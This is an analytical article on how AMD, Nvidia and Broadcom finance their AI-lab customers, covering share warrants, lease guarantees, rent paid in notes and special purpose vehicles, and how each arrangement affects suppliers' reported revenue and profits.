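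US law puts strict rules on companies that count as investment funds. If OpenAI's AMD stake grows so large that OpenAI might count as one, the contract lets it transfer the shares to outside investors, including its own shareholders, as long as those shareholders don't compete with AMD. This presumably rules out Nvidia, which also holds OpenAI shares.

### What the customers have received so far

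Neither OpenAI nor Meta, which holds a similar warrant, has received any shares. No batch of either warrant had met its conditions by 26 September 2026, according to International Business Times' *The Deal With Meta & OpenAI Just Cost AMD $1.1 Billion* (2026). AMD had only just begun shipping MI450 chips and was far short of the gigawatt required for the first batch. It has nevertheless begun to record the warrants' cost in its accounts, with a $1.1 billion charge in the third quarter.

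The share-price targets could be easier to meet than the delivery requirements. AMD was worth $267.23 billion before it announced the OpenAI deal, according to RTÉ, or about $165 a share. The price has since passed $600, the highest target in the warrants, according to Insider Monkey's *AMD Crossed $600, So Does Meta Get 160 Million AMD Shares*. By 3 November 2026 it had fallen to about $484. However high the price goes, a customer gets nothing if it has not taken delivery of enough chips.

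### What the warrant is worth for each dollar of chips

Comparing the warrant with Nvidia's investment requires an estimate of AMD's revenue from the six gigawatts, because AMD has not published a price per gigawatt. VectorShift's summary of AMD's results call in late 2025 puts the potential revenue from the OpenAI deal at well over $100 billion, so the table uses $100 billion as a low estimate. The last column instead assumes that AMD earns as much per gigawatt as UBS estimated for Nvidia, which gives $210 billion.

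| AMD share price | Value of 160 million shares | Per dollar of chips, if AMD earns $100bn | Per dollar of chips, if AMD earns $210bn |
|---|---|---|---|
| $165 (before the deal) | $26.4bn | 26 cents | 13 cents |
| $484 (3 November 2026) | $77.4bn | 77 cents | 37 cents |
| $600 (target for the last batch) | $96.0bn | 96 cents | 46 cents |

At AMD's share price before the deal, the warrant is worth 26 cents per dollar of chips on the low estimate, close to the 29 cents Nvidia had offered two weeks earlier. But Nvidia would have received OpenAI shares for its money, while AMD receives only the order, so AMD's warrant is a real discount whatever happens to OpenAI's value.

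The figures for $165 and $484 also overstate what OpenAI would collect at those prices, because OpenAI can't earn the last batch of shares until AMD's share price reaches $600. At $600, OpenAI could earn every share, and under the low revenue estimate AMD would give back nearly the whole price of the chips.

AMD's shares closed at $504.80 on 30 October 2026 and at $466.84 on the next trading day, according to EconoTimes' *AMD Reports Record $13.38 Billion Quarter as Options Trade Nears Expiry* (2026). The drop cut the paper value of each warrant by about $6 billion. OpenAI can hardly budget around a subsidy whose value changes that much in a day.

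The last batch of shares gives OpenAI a strong reason to complete the purchase. If each of the six gigawatts earned the same number of shares, the sixth would bring OpenAI about 27 million, worth $16 billion at $600 a share. AMD would earn about $17 billion from that gigawatt on the low estimate and $35 billion on the high one. A rival with a better chip in 2029 would have to beat AMD's price minus the value of those shares, which could be difficult even for Nvidia.

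### Meta's warrant and AMD's investment in Anthropic

In February 2026 AMD gave a warrant to Meta, which trains its own AI models. AMD's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026) lists almost the same terms: 160 million shares at a cent each, a binding order for the first gigawatt, purchases of six gigawatts to receive all the shares, and a top share-price target of $600. Meta has until February 2031. Purchases by other companies count only if they are for the sole benefit of Meta and its affiliates. The deal could be worth more than $100 billion to AMD, according to The Republic, so the low-estimate column in the table also applies to Meta.

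Unlike OpenAI, Meta had large profits from advertising and did not need AMD's help to pay for a first order. Meta received the same terms anyway, which suggests that AMD was mainly paying customers to accept the risk of a new product, and only partly making up for their shortage of money. A large buyer that moves to AMD has to adapt its software, and its early orders show other buyers that the chips work. AMD said the warrant would "further align strategic interests". Suppliers outside AI have also given warrants to customers. In 2017, the fuel-cell maker Plug Power gave Amazon warrants that Amazon earned by spending more.

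Fortune (2026) reported that AMD's shares rose about 24% on the day it announced the OpenAI deal, adding more than $60 billion to its market value, and more than 9% in premarket trading on the day of the Meta deal. The $60 billion gain was more than twice what the whole OpenAI warrant would have been worth at the share price before the announcement. Part of the value that AMD promised its customers therefore came from investors' enthusiasm for the deals.

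By the summer of 2026 AMD had also begun to buy its customers' shares. In July it committed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, which plans to deploy up to two gigawatts of AMD's MI450 chips, starting in the first half of 2027. AMD announced no warrant with this deal. AMD will also use Claude, Anthropic's AI model, across its engineering teams, so some of its money will return to Anthropic as ordinary sales. In October AMD agreed to put $1 billion into a share offering by Meta, after Nvidia had put in $3 billion, according to *AMD to invest $1bn in Meta as its Helios racks start running* (Dina, 2026).

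The next table shows how much support each chipmaker offers per gigawatt of its chips. Each sum is spread evenly over the planned capacity, and AMD's warrants are valued as if the customers earned every share.

| Deal | Planned capacity | Support per gigawatt | What the chipmaker gets besides the order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia and OpenAI, 2025 plan | At least 10 GW | Up to $10bn | OpenAI shares |
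| Nvidia and OpenAI, 2026 | 5 GW | $6bn | OpenAI shares |
| Nvidia and Anthropic, 2025 | Up to 1 GW | $10bn | Anthropic shares |
| AMD and OpenAI, 2025 | Up to 6 GW | $4.4bn at $165 a share, $12.9bn at $484 | Nothing |
| AMD and Meta, 2026 | Up to 6 GW | $12.9bn at $484 a share | Nothing |
| AMD and Anthropic, 2026 | Up to 2 GW | Up to $2.5bn | Anthropic shares |

Anthropic's deal cost AMD far less than the other two. Anthropic was short of compute in 2026 and had less room to bargain, and AMD already had OpenAI and Meta as customers for the same chips. The size of the support seems to depend on which company needs the other more. This fits the view that much of the support is a negotiated discount, which shrinks when chips are scarce.

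### Who gains and who loses when demand changes

If demand for AI keeps rising, Nvidia will sell more chips and its shares in labs will gain value. If OpenAI's value doubled, Nvidia would make $30 billion on the shares it agreed to buy in 2026. OpenAI's other shareholders would regret that the company had sold those shares so cheaply, but it would have had the money when it needed it.

A boom makes AMD's warrants more expensive but also leaves AMD better able to afford them. At $600 a share, AMD's existing shares would be worth about $705 billion more than before the OpenAI deal, and OpenAI's 160 million shares would be worth $96 billion. OpenAI would own about 9% of AMD if it kept them all. If Meta also earned its full warrant, the two companies together would own about 16%, diluting AMD's other shareholders.

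Whether this is a good deal for AMD's shareholders depends, as with Nvidia, on whether the customers would have bought the chips anyway. The price targets protect shareholders from handing over shares while AMD struggles. But if the stock reaches those targets, AMD has to hand over the same shares whether the rise came from OpenAI's orders or from general enthusiasm for chip companies.

In a slump, Nvidia loses on both its OpenAI shares and its chip sales, the "wrong-way risk" that worries the IMF. Suppose OpenAI used only two of its five planned gigawatts and its shares lost half their value. Nvidia would lose $15 billion on the shares and $105 billion of sales, which would have brought in about $79 billion of gross profit. Most of the damage would come from the lost sales, which Nvidia would suffer even if it had never bought a share. OpenAI would keep the $30 billion Nvidia invested, since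 a company does not have to repay its shareholders.

AMD's warrants would shield it from part of the same slump. It would lose orders too, but customers who bought less would earn fewer shares, and a low share price could stop them from earning any. Beyond its $1 billion of Meta shares, AMD would have no investment in OpenAI or Meta to write off. OpenAI would fare worse, because it would lose its discount when raising money was hardest and would still owe AMD for the first gigawatt. If it had counted on selling AMD shares to pay for later deliveries, it would need to find the cash elsewhere or give up the capacity.

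AMD's shareholders would do worst if a boom came before the slump. OpenAI could earn its shares and sell them while prices were high. AMD would then face falling orders with up to 160 million more shares in circulation, and could not take any back.

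## Guarantees, chip leases and rent paid in notes

Nvidia pays cash upfront when it buys shares, and AMD's warrants could give its customers a sizeable part of the company. A supplier can also finance a customer without giving up cash or shares at the start. It can promise to pay the customer's landlord or lenders if the customer fails, promise to buy capacity the customer can't sell, or let the customer pay its bills later.

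Such promises are valuable because lenders charge young companies high interest rates. Kahn found some startups paying 15%, while the top of Microsoft's range was 9%. On $10 billion of borrowing, that difference comes to $600 million a year. A guarantor with a strong balance sheet can remove much of that cost, and spends nothing unless the borrower fails. Nvidia had guaranteed up to $118 billion by 25 October 2026 and had paid out nothing, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Had Made No Guarantee Payments as of Oct. 25* (2026).

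### Nvidia's guarantee at the Ohio campus

Most of the $118 billion concerns one site. SB Energy, a developer that belongs to the Japanese investment group SoftBank, plans to build a data-centre campus at a former uranium enrichment plant in Pike County, Ohio. It will own the buildings and rent them to an affiliate of OpenAI for 20 years. The first stage has room for 4.25 gigawatts of computing equipment, and a second stage could add 3.75 gigawatts. Nvidia (2026) announced its part in the project on 17 August.

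SB Energy has to borrow heavily to build the campus, and its lenders care a great deal about who will pay the rent. The law firm Clifford Chance explains in *The Data Center Lease is the Bond* (2026) that a data-centre bond can be rated only as highly as the tenant's own credit and the guarantee behind the rent allow. OpenAI has no investment-grade credit rating. Nvidia therefore agreed to give residual value guarantees, which are promises to cover the shortfall if a leased asset or a lease proves to be worth less than a set amount. The Form 8-K that Nvidia filed on 17 August and its next quarterly report set out the main terms:

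- **Trigger.** Nvidia has to pay only if OpenAI misses lease payments, or becomes insolvent and defaults on a lease.
- **Limit.** Nvidia will pay no more than $105 billion across all the leases.
- **Start.** Each guarantee generally takes effect when its lease begins, after SB Energy has finished that part of the site. There are nine phases, and Nvidia expects the first to be ready in its 2029 financial year, which starts in early 2028.
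- **Decline.** The guaranteed amount for each phase should shrink over the 20-year lease as OpenAI pays its rent.
- **End.** A guarantee ends after 20 years, or earlier if OpenAI obtains a satisfactory credit rating or ends the lease under its own terms.
- **Reimbursement.** OpenAI has to repay Nvidia for anything it pays out.

In return, the site will use only Nvidia's AI systems, with a few exceptions. Nvidia will also invest $1.5 billion in SB Energy, OpenAI's landlord, which OpenAI already partly owns. Nvidia will then be a shareholder in both landlord and tenant, as well as the guarantor and chip supplier.

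Backing a data centre differs less from backing its rent than the headline of The Next Web's *Nvidia is not backing OpenAI's rent. It is backing the buildings* (2026) implies. The article argues that this rewriting matters more than the size of the guarantee. But Nvidia's *Securing the Infrastructure of Intelligence*, a post defending the deal, describes support for "defined portions of lease and power payments" as well as a commitment on the site's residual value. A data centre is also worth roughly what a tenant will pay to use it, so guaranteeing its value largely means guaranteeing rent.

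The guarantee does not cover the chips. Nvidia estimates that each generation of its systems in the first stage would bring it $150 billion to $200 billion of revenue, and OpenAI or its partners will have to raise that money separately. The guarantee also does not protect anyone against delays and cost overruns before a building opens. Clifford Chance classes bonds as high-yield, with investors bearing the construction risk, if their outside support is capped or starts only when the rent does. Nvidia's guarantee is capped and starts with the rent, so SB Energy's lenders may charge much more during construction than they would for a loan to Nvidia itself.

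### What a default would cost Nvidia

If OpenAI stops paying, SB Energy first tries to find a new tenant at the same price and then tries to sell the site. Nvidia has some control over this process. It can take over the lease itself, require SB Energy to look for a new tenant, start a sale, let the lease end, or wait for up to a year while covering certain project costs. Nvidia then owes the smaller of two amounts:

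*Nvidia's payment = the smaller of (1) what remains of the $105 billion cap and (2) the guaranteed value minus what the new lease or sale brings in*

The payment is zero if the new lease or sale brings in at least the guaranteed value. State of AI's *Nvidia Just Guaranteed $105 Billion of OpenAI's Rent* (2026) points out that the 8-K gave the cap but not the guaranteed values, which matter more than the cap in most defaults. The example below therefore uses an invented value.

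Suppose OpenAI becomes insolvent in 2031, when all nine phases are open and the guaranteed values of the leases total $90 billion. Rents have fallen, so SB Energy can sign new tenants to leases worth only $50 billion in total, which leaves a shortfall of $40 billion. Nvidia has made no earlier payments, so the full $105 billion cap remains and Nvidia pays the whole shortfall. It then asks OpenAI to repay it. If OpenAI's creditors get 10 cents on the dollar, Nvidia recovers $4 billion and loses $36 billion.

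Nvidia's loss would depend mostly on the new tenants. It would be zero if they paid the old rent and the full $90 billion if nobody wanted the site at any price. The cap would limit Nvidia's payment only if the guaranteed values added up to more than $105 billion, or if Nvidia had already paid out on an earlier default.

State of AI argues that OpenAI's promise to reimburse Nvidia is nearly empty, because it applies only when OpenAI has shown that it can't pay. That is right if OpenAI collapses outright, but a company can also miss its rent in a cash crisis, raise new money and survive, and Nvidia would then have a real claim on it. The promise also discourages OpenAI from abandoning the campus for cheaper space elsewhere, because it would still owe Nvidia for any shortfall.

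The article's better argument is that OpenAI would be most likely to fail during a slump in AI, when few other companies would want 4.25 gigawatts of capacity in rural Ohio. No one has yet had to find a new tenant for an AI campus of several gigawatts, so there are no past prices to go by. Nvidia answers that many kinds of customer use its chips, from cloud companies to startups, and any of them could take over the space. Which view is more accurate depends on why OpenAI fails. If it loses its customers to Anthropic or Google while demand for AI stays strong, rivals might compete for a site that already has power. But if AI spending as a whole is lower than the industry expected, Nvidia will be looking for tenants among companies that are also cutting back.

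Nvidia could gain more than the most it could lose. At its recent gross margin of about 75%, $150 billion of sales, the low estimate for a single generation of chips, would bring in about $112 billion of gross profit, more than the cap on its losses. But OpenAI would first have to find the money for those chips, and some of the sales might have gone ahead at other sites without a guarantee.

In its post, Nvidia denies that this is circular financing: "No. OpenAI will pay the lease." OpenAI will do so if all goes well, but the borrower would also pay the mortgage in Goldberg's comparison, which the parents only co-sign. Nvidia concedes in the same post that many labs are growing faster than their "long-term credit profiles can support". Its guarantee ends when OpenAI gets a good credit rating, so until then it substitutes for one. Nvidia's credit gets OpenAI cheaper or larger financing for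 its buildings, which OpenAI fills with Nvidia's chips. To that extent, the arrangement is circular under the definition used here.

### The larger sums reported in July

Three weeks before Nvidia signed the guarantee, the Wall Street Journal and Bloomberg reported that it was considering a much larger commitment. Axios' *Nvidia reignites "circular" financing concerns as it weighs OpenAI deal* (2026) summarised the reports as a $250 billion guarantee for the Ohio project and a separate arrangement to finance $350 billion of Nvidia chips for OpenAI. These add up to the $600 billion in Francis's account of the July reports. Nvidia's shares fell 4.5% that morning.

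Nvidia signed a guarantee $145 billion smaller than the $250 billion reported in July, a reduction that Hong (2026), in *OpenAI data center deal with Nvidia comes in $145 billion lower*, linked to concerns about artificial demand for chips. Much of the reduction comes from covering fewer buildings. Constantin (2026), in *Nvidia in talks to guarantee $250bn of OpenAI data centre debt*, tied the July figure to the whole campus, which has 10 gigawatts of power, enough by Nvidia's account for 8 gigawatts of computing equipment. On that basis, the guarantee fell from about $31 billion per gigawatt in the July plan to about $25 billion in the signed deal. If Nvidia uses its option to support the second stage at the same rate, its total guarantee for the campus would rise to about $198 billion. Most of the original plan therefore remains possible, but only Nvidia can decide whether to go further.

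The August deal did not include the loan for chips. A week earlier, Nvidia had signed preliminary agreements with six financial firms, including Apollo, BlackRock and Blackstone, to raise more than $500 billion from outside investors. State of AI reports that Vivek Arya of Bank of America saw this as a move away from vendor financing, since banks would carry the burden, while traders at Wells Fargo thought Nvidia would remain part of the financing. The guarantee a week later supports the Wells Fargo view, because Nvidia still had to take on some of the risk to get this site built, even if outside investors supply most of the cash.

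### Smaller guarantees and promises to buy unsold capacity

Nvidia had tried the same idea with neoclouds. Its first such guarantee, from late 2025, was capped at $860 million. By 26 July 2026 it had guaranteed $3.5 billion of neoclouds' data-centre leases, according to its quarterly report (Nvidia, 2026). The neoclouds had placed $712 million in escrow, where a third party holds it in case they default. These leases are shorter than in the Ohio deal, and Nvidia's risk falls to zero over five to seven years as the neoclouds pay their rent.

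Nvidia's guarantees totaled $118 billion in October. Excluding the $105 billion for Ohio, those for other partners came to about $13 billion, almost four times the July figure. Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, said the company would stay selective about such deals, according to International Business Times' *Nvidia's AI Financing Guarantees Hit $118 Billion* (2026).

Some neoclouds have given warrants in return for this help. Nscale, a British neocloud, gave them to Nvidia for guaranteeing a lease. This is the reverse of AMD's warrants, because here the customer gives the supplier the right to buy its shares. Nvidia is in effect selling insurance, with possible future profits on the shares as the premium.

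Suppose a neocloud gives Nvidia warrants worth $50 million for guaranteeing $500 million of rent. If the neocloud prospers, the warrants might become worth $200 million, and the guarantee would cost Nvidia nothing. If it fails, Nvidia has to pay the rent and the warrants become worthless. Had Nvidia been paid in cash, it would still have $50 million to set against the loss. The arrangement suits a neocloud with little cash, but it suits Nvidia only if most of its neocloud partners succeed. In the quarter to July 2026, Nvidia also received warrants over the shares of listed companies, which were worth $824 million at the quarter's end.

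Nvidia's arrangement with CoreWeave protects the neocloud against a lack of customers instead of protecting its landlord. In September 2025 CoreWeave disclosed an order from Nvidia with an initial value of $6.3 billion. Until April 2032, Nvidia must buy any capacity that CoreWeave can't sell to other customers. CoreWeave can show lenders this guaranteed minimum level of sales, which makes it easier to borrow money for more Nvidia chips.

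Nvidia has since made similar promises to other neoclouds, some of which give it a share of the revenue. Kress told investors in August 2026 that Nvidia guarantees to pay for a minimum part of a data centre's capacity and takes a cut of rental revenue above that level, as Fortune (2026) reported. Suppose Nvidia guarantees the first $400 million of annual rent at a data centre that could earn $1 billion a year. If outside customers rent only $300 million of capacity, Nvidia pays the remaining $100 million. If they rent $900 million, Nvidia pays nothing and receives a share of the $500 million above the minimum, which at 10% would be $50 million.

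Kress said of this model that "we get paid twice", once for the hardware and again from the rent. She also said that Nvidia was not making loans and that independent lenders still assess each deal on its merits. Both statements are accurate, but those lenders take Nvidia's promise to pay into account.

At the end of July, these promises to neoclouds added up to $36 billion, spread over the years to 2032 and beyond. The amount falls as other customers or Nvidia's own researchers use the capacity. A neocloud can also stop supplying Nvidia and sell to someone else at a better price. Nvidia gets the capacity only when nobody else will pay more, so it would have to pay the most in a slump.

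In another version, Nvidia rents the data centre itself. It has signed leases of about fifteen years, worth $20 billion in all. They start in its 2028 and 2029 financial years, and Nvidia expects to hand them over to other companies before or after then. This is riskier for Nvidia than a guarantee, because a guarantor pays only if the tenant defaults, while Nvidia will owe this rent from the first day unless another company takes over the lease.

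### Broadcom's offer to take notes instead of rent

Broadcom has gone further than Nvidia for its main AI lab customer. In April 2026 Anthropic (2026) announced an agreement with Google and Broadcom for several gigawatts of Google's TPU chips, to come online from 2027. Under a contract that took effect on 31 March 2026, Anthropic can pay Broadcom's rent for chips with notes, which are written promises to pay later. Rijo found the terms among the documents that Anthropic published with its S-1:

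1. Broadcom leases equipment to an Anthropic subsidiary, which owes it a fee every quarter.
2. Anthropic can issue a note to Broadcom for the fee instead of paying cash. It can do this for up to $42 billion of fees.
3. Broadcom never hands over any cash. The notes exist only to cover the rent.
4. Interest also needs no cash at first. Each quarter it becomes part of the debt and starts to earn interest itself.

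A note that Anthropic issues in normal conditions carries 9% interest a year, and one that it issues in what the contract calls a Breach Period carries 13%. To see what this costs, take a single $1 billion rent bill that Anthropic pays with a note and repays five years later. At 9% a year, the debt grows by 2.25% each quarter for 20 quarters:

*$1 billion × 1.0225^20 = about $1.56 billion*

At 13%, it grows by 3.25% each quarter:

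*$1 billion × 1.0325^20 = about $1.90 billion*

| Years after Anthropic issues the note | Debt at 9% | Debt at 13% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1.00bn | $1.00bn |
| 1 | $1.09bn | $1.14bn |
| 3 | $1.31bn | $1.47bn |
| 5 | $1.56bn | $1.90bn |

If Anthropic used the whole $42 billion in equal amounts over five years, it would issue $2.1 billion of notes each quarter. At 9% interest, it would owe about $52 billion at the end, including $10 billion of interest. If every note carried 13%, it would owe about $58 billion. The $52 billion is about nine months of Anthropic's revenue at its latest quarterly rate.

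The notes' 9% interest rate is high. In June 2026 Nvidia issued five-year bonds at an effective rate of 4.6%, at which $1 billion would grow to only about $1.26 billion in five years. Anthropic has far more cash since its IPO, so it has little reason to borrow at 9% now. The notes look more like a reserve that it arranged in the spring, before it had that money. In a bad year, or if Anthropic delayed a model and had less income than it expected, it could use the notes to keep its chips without paying the rent in cash, though its debts would grow.

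Broadcom takes on a lot of risk in return for the interest. It has to pay its own suppliers in cash to make the chips, and if Anthropic uses the notes, Broadcom may wait years before it gets any of that money back. If Anthropic went bankrupt in the meantime, Broadcom would be left with unpaid notes. It could presumably take back the equipment, but other AI companies might also be spending less by then. By contrast, Nvidia pays nothing under its Ohio guarantee if OpenAI keeps paying.

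### The $63 billion vehicle that buys chips for Anthropic

A supplier that doesn't want to wait for its money can bring in lenders to pay it sooner. They usually lend to a special purpose vehicle, a separate company created to borrow money, own assets and lease them out. On 26 October 2026, the day that Anthropic published its S-1, Broadcom's *Bank of America, Blackstone, Citi and Morgan Stanley Announce Landmark $63 Billion* (2026) described the largest such deal for Anthropic so far. It works in four steps:

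1. The vehicle borrows up to $63 billion.
2. It buys AI chips and networking equipment from Broadcom, which gets paid for them without waiting for Anthropic's rent.
3. It leases the equipment to Anthropic, with deliveries starting in 2027.
4. It uses Anthropic's rent to pay interest and repay its lenders.

If the vehicle can't pay its debt, first-lien lenders have the first claim on the equipment, and second-lien lenders receive only what is left. Bank of America, Citi and Morgan Stanley are arranging the first-lien debt, and Blackstone has committed to provide the second-lien debt. Broadcom is giving the vehicle residual value support equal to the first-lien debt.

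Broadcom did not publish the size of each layer, but an earlier deal allows a rough estimate. In June 2026, investors led by the asset manager Apollo committed $34.5 billion to a similar vehicle that buys more than a gigawatt of Google's TPU systems and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Broadcom supported $30 billion of that debt, or 87%, according to the research group Epoch AI. If the October deal has the same proportions, Broadcom's support covers about $55 billion.

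Suppose Anthropic stops paying after two years, when the vehicle still owes $40 billion of first-lien debt and $8 billion of second-lien debt. If the vehicle can sell the used equipment for only $20 billion, the first-lien lenders get all of it, Broadcom pays them the other $20 billion, and the second-lien lenders lose all $8 billion. If the equipment sells for $45 billion, the first-lien lenders are fully repaid, Blackstone's second-lien layer loses $3 billion, and Broadcom pays nothing. The news site Forkast also describes Broadcom's promise on the senior debt in the June deal as applying if Anthropic defaults on its rent or if the resale value falls short.

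Hock Tan, Broadcom's chief executive, said the October deal validates that "there is capital available to finance such growth". It shows this only for lenders backed by Broadcom and for one firm that was willing to take the riskier layer. The June deal is a better test of what investors think of Anthropic alone. Epoch AI sees the $4.5 billion without support as a sign that investors were willing to take direct exposure to the company. But that was only 13% of the total, and Semafor reported that some lenders turned it down because Anthropic would not show them detailed financial figures. Buyers of the supported notes had less reason to care, because Broadcom would cover their losses. Now that Anthropic's accounts are public, lenders can judge its finances, and a large loan without Broadcom's support would be much stronger evidence of confidence in the lab.

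Broadcom's support carries a risk that Nvidia avoids in Ohio, because chips lose much of their value within a few years as better ones appear. A data-centre building with a power connection can last for decades and house several generations of chips. New customers may also be harder to find for TPUs, because many AI companies have written their software for Nvidia's chips, but Google uses TPUs widely and could buy them. Broadcom's exposure should still fall faster than Nvidia's, because a five-year lease lets the vehicle repay its debt much sooner than a 20-year one would.

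Broadcom did not say in its release whether the vehicle's chips replace any that Anthropic could have rented with notes, so adding the $63 billion to the $42 billion might count the same equipment twice.

### Who bears the loss at each step

The table shows how a loss passes through the three largest arrangements. In each column, the loss starts in the top row and moves down when the company or assets in a row can't absorb it.

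| Step | Ohio campus | Broadcom's notes | $63 billion vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|
| The supplier or builder hasn't finished the work | SB Energy's owners lose first, then its lenders. Nvidia's guarantee hasn't started. | Broadcom | Broadcom, until the vehicle buys the equipment |
| The lab stops paying | SB Energy looks for a new tenant or a buyer | Broadcom holds unpaid notes and tries to reuse the equipment | The vehicle sells the equipment or leases it to someone else |
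| The new tenant or sale brings in too little | Nvidia pays the shortfall on the guaranteed value, up to its cap, and asks OpenAI to repay it | Broadcom bears the whole shortfall | Second-lien lenders lose first, then Broadcom covers any gap on the first-lien debt |
| The supplier's promise does not cover everything | SB Energy's owners lose first, then its lenders | No one else shares the loss | First-lien lenders lose only if Broadcom can't pay |

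Outside investors carry a real part of the risk in Ohio, especially during construction. In the October vehicle, they provide the cash, but Broadcom keeps the largest part of the risk that Anthropic won't pay. With the notes, Broadcom provides the equipment and keeps all of that risk.

If Anthropic collapsed, Broadcom would also lose one of its largest customers for future chips, and the shares it bought in the private sale alongside Anthropic's IPO would lose value. Broadcom is thus Anthropic's supplier, shareholder, guarantor and possible creditor, and Anthropic has warned its investors that these roles may conflict.

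The promises mainly protect landlords and lenders, and the lab still owes its rent in full. Nvidia's guarantee may have made OpenAI's leases cheaper, but it does not let OpenAI pay less if it needs fewer machines. Anthropic can postpone a bill to Broadcom for a few years, but the bill will then be larger. Nvidia's guarantee also helps OpenAI only with buildings in Ohio that will hold Nvidia's systems, a limit that does not apply to the cash from Nvidia's share purchase.

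## What the deals do to reported sales, profits and order books

Share purchases, warrants and guarantees can all help a lab pay for the same chips, but they produce very different figures in the supplier's accounts. Suppose a supplier pays $10 billion for new shares in a lab. In each of the next three years, the lab buys $10 billion of the supplier's chips, which cost $4 billion to make. The example ignores tax and other costs.

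| Supplier's accounts | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 10 | 10 | 10 | 30 |
| Profit | 6 | 6 | 6 | 18 |
| Cash flow, including the share purchase | -4 | 6 | 6 | 8 |
| Lab shares owned at year's end | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Buying the shares does not reduce the supplier's profit, because it swaps cash for something of equal value. In the first year the supplier reports a $6 billion profit, although it pays out $4 billion more than it receives.

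The lab treats the $10 billion as money from a shareholder, so it doesn't count as income. It records the chips as assets and, if it expects them to last five years, charges a fifth of their cost against profit each year.

| Lab's accounts | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cash from the supplier | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Cash paid for chips | -10 | -10 | -10 | -30 |
| Cash needed from others | 0 | 10 | 10 | 20 |
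| Chip cost charged against profit | 2 | 4 | 6 | 12 |

After three years the supplier has reported all its profit on the sales, while the lab has recorded as expenses only $12 billion of the $30 billion it spent. Any sale of long-lasting equipment has this effect, whether or not the seller helps fund it. This timing difference makes an industry look more profitable during a building boom than it will a few years later.

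If the lab fails and its shares become worthless, the supplier writes off $10 billion, which leaves it with $8 billion of profit and $8 billion of cash over the three years. A $10 billion price cut would have left it with the same profit and cash. But the price cut would also have reduced its revenue to $20 billion and its gross margin from 60% to 40%, and investors would have seen both changes while the sales were happening.

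### Why a warrant reduces revenue and a share purchase usually doesn't

Under ASC 606, the US revenue standard, a seller that pays its own customer must subtract the payment from revenue unless it receives something distinct in return, meaning something useful to it apart from the sale. If it pays more than that thing is worth, it subtracts the excess. If it can't estimate the thing's fair value, it subtracts the whole payment.

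The shares are separate from the chip order, so the supplier can report the full $30 billion in sales if it paid a fair price for them. If the shares were worth only $7 billion, it should subtract the $3 billion it overpaid and report $27 billion. A private lab has no daily share price, so the supplier and its auditors judge the shares' value mostly by what other investors paid at about the same time.

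Alphabet (2026), Google's parent, subtracts from its revenue the incentives and credits it expects to give customers. But if a cloud provider exchanges credits for a lab's shares, the lab has paid for its computing in shares, and the provider can report the shares' value as revenue.

Suppose the supplier instead gives the lab a warrant to buy the supplier's shares. The warrant is worth $10 billion on the day they sign, and the lab earns a third of it with each year's purchases. The supplier gets only the order in return, so it subtracts about $3.3 billion from revenue each year. It reports $6.7 billion of revenue and $2.7 billion of profit a year, but takes in $6 billion of cash after costs, because issuing the warrant uses no cash. The lab treats the warrant as a discount and records the three years of chips at $20 billion.

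The supplier generally fixes this deduction from revenue at the warrant's value when it grants the warrant. If that value is $10 billion and the supplier's shares then triple, its shareholders give up about $30 billion of stock, but revenue falls by only $10 billion in total. At the highest price target, the AMD shares that OpenAI can earn would be worth more than three times their value just before the deal, so in a boom AMD's accounts will understate the cost to its shareholders.

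A guarantee barely affects the accounts at first. The supplier records a liability for roughly what it would charge an unrelated company for the same protection, and increases it if a default becomes more likely. At the end of June 2026, Alphabet had promised to cover up to $43.8 billion of other companies' data-centre bills if they defaulted, and had recorded a liability of $0.8 billion, about 2% of the maximum.

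The next table compares the results over three years, in billions of dollars, if the supplier helps the lab in each of these ways. "Paid in full" means the lab defaults and the supplier recovers nothing.

| Form of support | Revenue | Profit | Cash | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shares that keep their value | 30 | 18 | 8 | Lab shares worth 10 |
| Shares that become worthless | 30 | 8 | 8 | Nothing |
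| Warrant | 20 | 8 | 18 | The lab can own part of the supplier |
| Guarantee, never used | About 30 | About 18 | 18 | A small liability until it ends |
| Guarantee, paid in full | About 30 | 8 | 8 | Nothing |
| Price cut | 20 | 8 | 8 | Nothing |

A supplier that wants its revenue to look strong has a reason to prefer buying shares in a lab or guaranteeing its debts over giving it warrants or price cuts. The accounting is still defensible, since nobody knows on the day of the sale whether the shares will lose their value or the lab will default. Its weakness is that the supplier records any later loss as an investment or credit loss, without reducing the revenue it already reported.

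### Gains on Anthropic's shares

Under US accounting rules, a company can carry a small stake in a private company at cost until someone buys similar shares at a different price. The company then revalues its stake to match that price and adds any gain to its profit. Amazon and Alphabet both use this method, so a funding round at Anthropic can increase their profits without either company selling any shares.

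Amazon (2025) reported $9.5 billion of pre-tax gains on Anthropic for the third quarter of 2025. In the first quarter of 2026, Amazon (2026) recorded gains of $16.8 billion, including $12.3 billion from a higher price for its Anthropic preferred shares. In the second quarter, Amazon (2026) had $53.4 billion of non-operating income, mainly from Anthropic, almost twice its operating income of $27.5 billion.

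Alphabet doesn't publish its gains on Anthropic separately from those on its other shareholdings, which include a large stake in SpaceX, listed in June 2026. Together, these gains added $77.1 billion to second-quarter net income after tax (Roytburg, 2026, *Anthropic and SpaceX just handed Google the biggest profit quarter*). The pre-tax gain was $99.0 billion, which implies a tax rate of about 22%. The table applies that rate to the other gains to estimate their share of net income. The figure for Alphabet's first-quarter net income comes from the investment site Value the Markets (2026).

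| Company and quarter | Net income | Gains before tax | Estimated share of net income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, third quarter of 2025 | $21.2bn | $9.5bn | 35% |
| Amazon, first quarter of 2026 | $30.3bn | $16.8bn | 43% |
| Amazon, second quarter of 2026 | $62.6bn | $53.4bn | 66% |
| Alphabet, third quarter of 2025 | $35.0bn | $10.7bn | 24% |
| Alphabet, first quarter of 2026 | $62.6bn | $36.9bn | 46% |
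| Alphabet, second quarter of 2026 | $112.1bn | $99.0bn | 69% |

By the end of June 2026, Alphabet had raised the recorded value of the private shares it still held by a total of $85.7 billion since buying them. Anthropic's shares account for only part of that increase, because Alphabet also holds shares in other private companies.

Profits fell when the gains stopped. Amazon's net income fell to $20.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026, a third of the previous quarter's, although AWS's operating income rose from $16.6 billion to $17.8 billion, according to Xinhua's *Amazon Q3 net sales rise 12 pct, net income declines* (2026). Alphabet lost $8.7 billion on its shareholdings that quarter, probably mostly on listed shares such as SpaceX, whose price changes daily.

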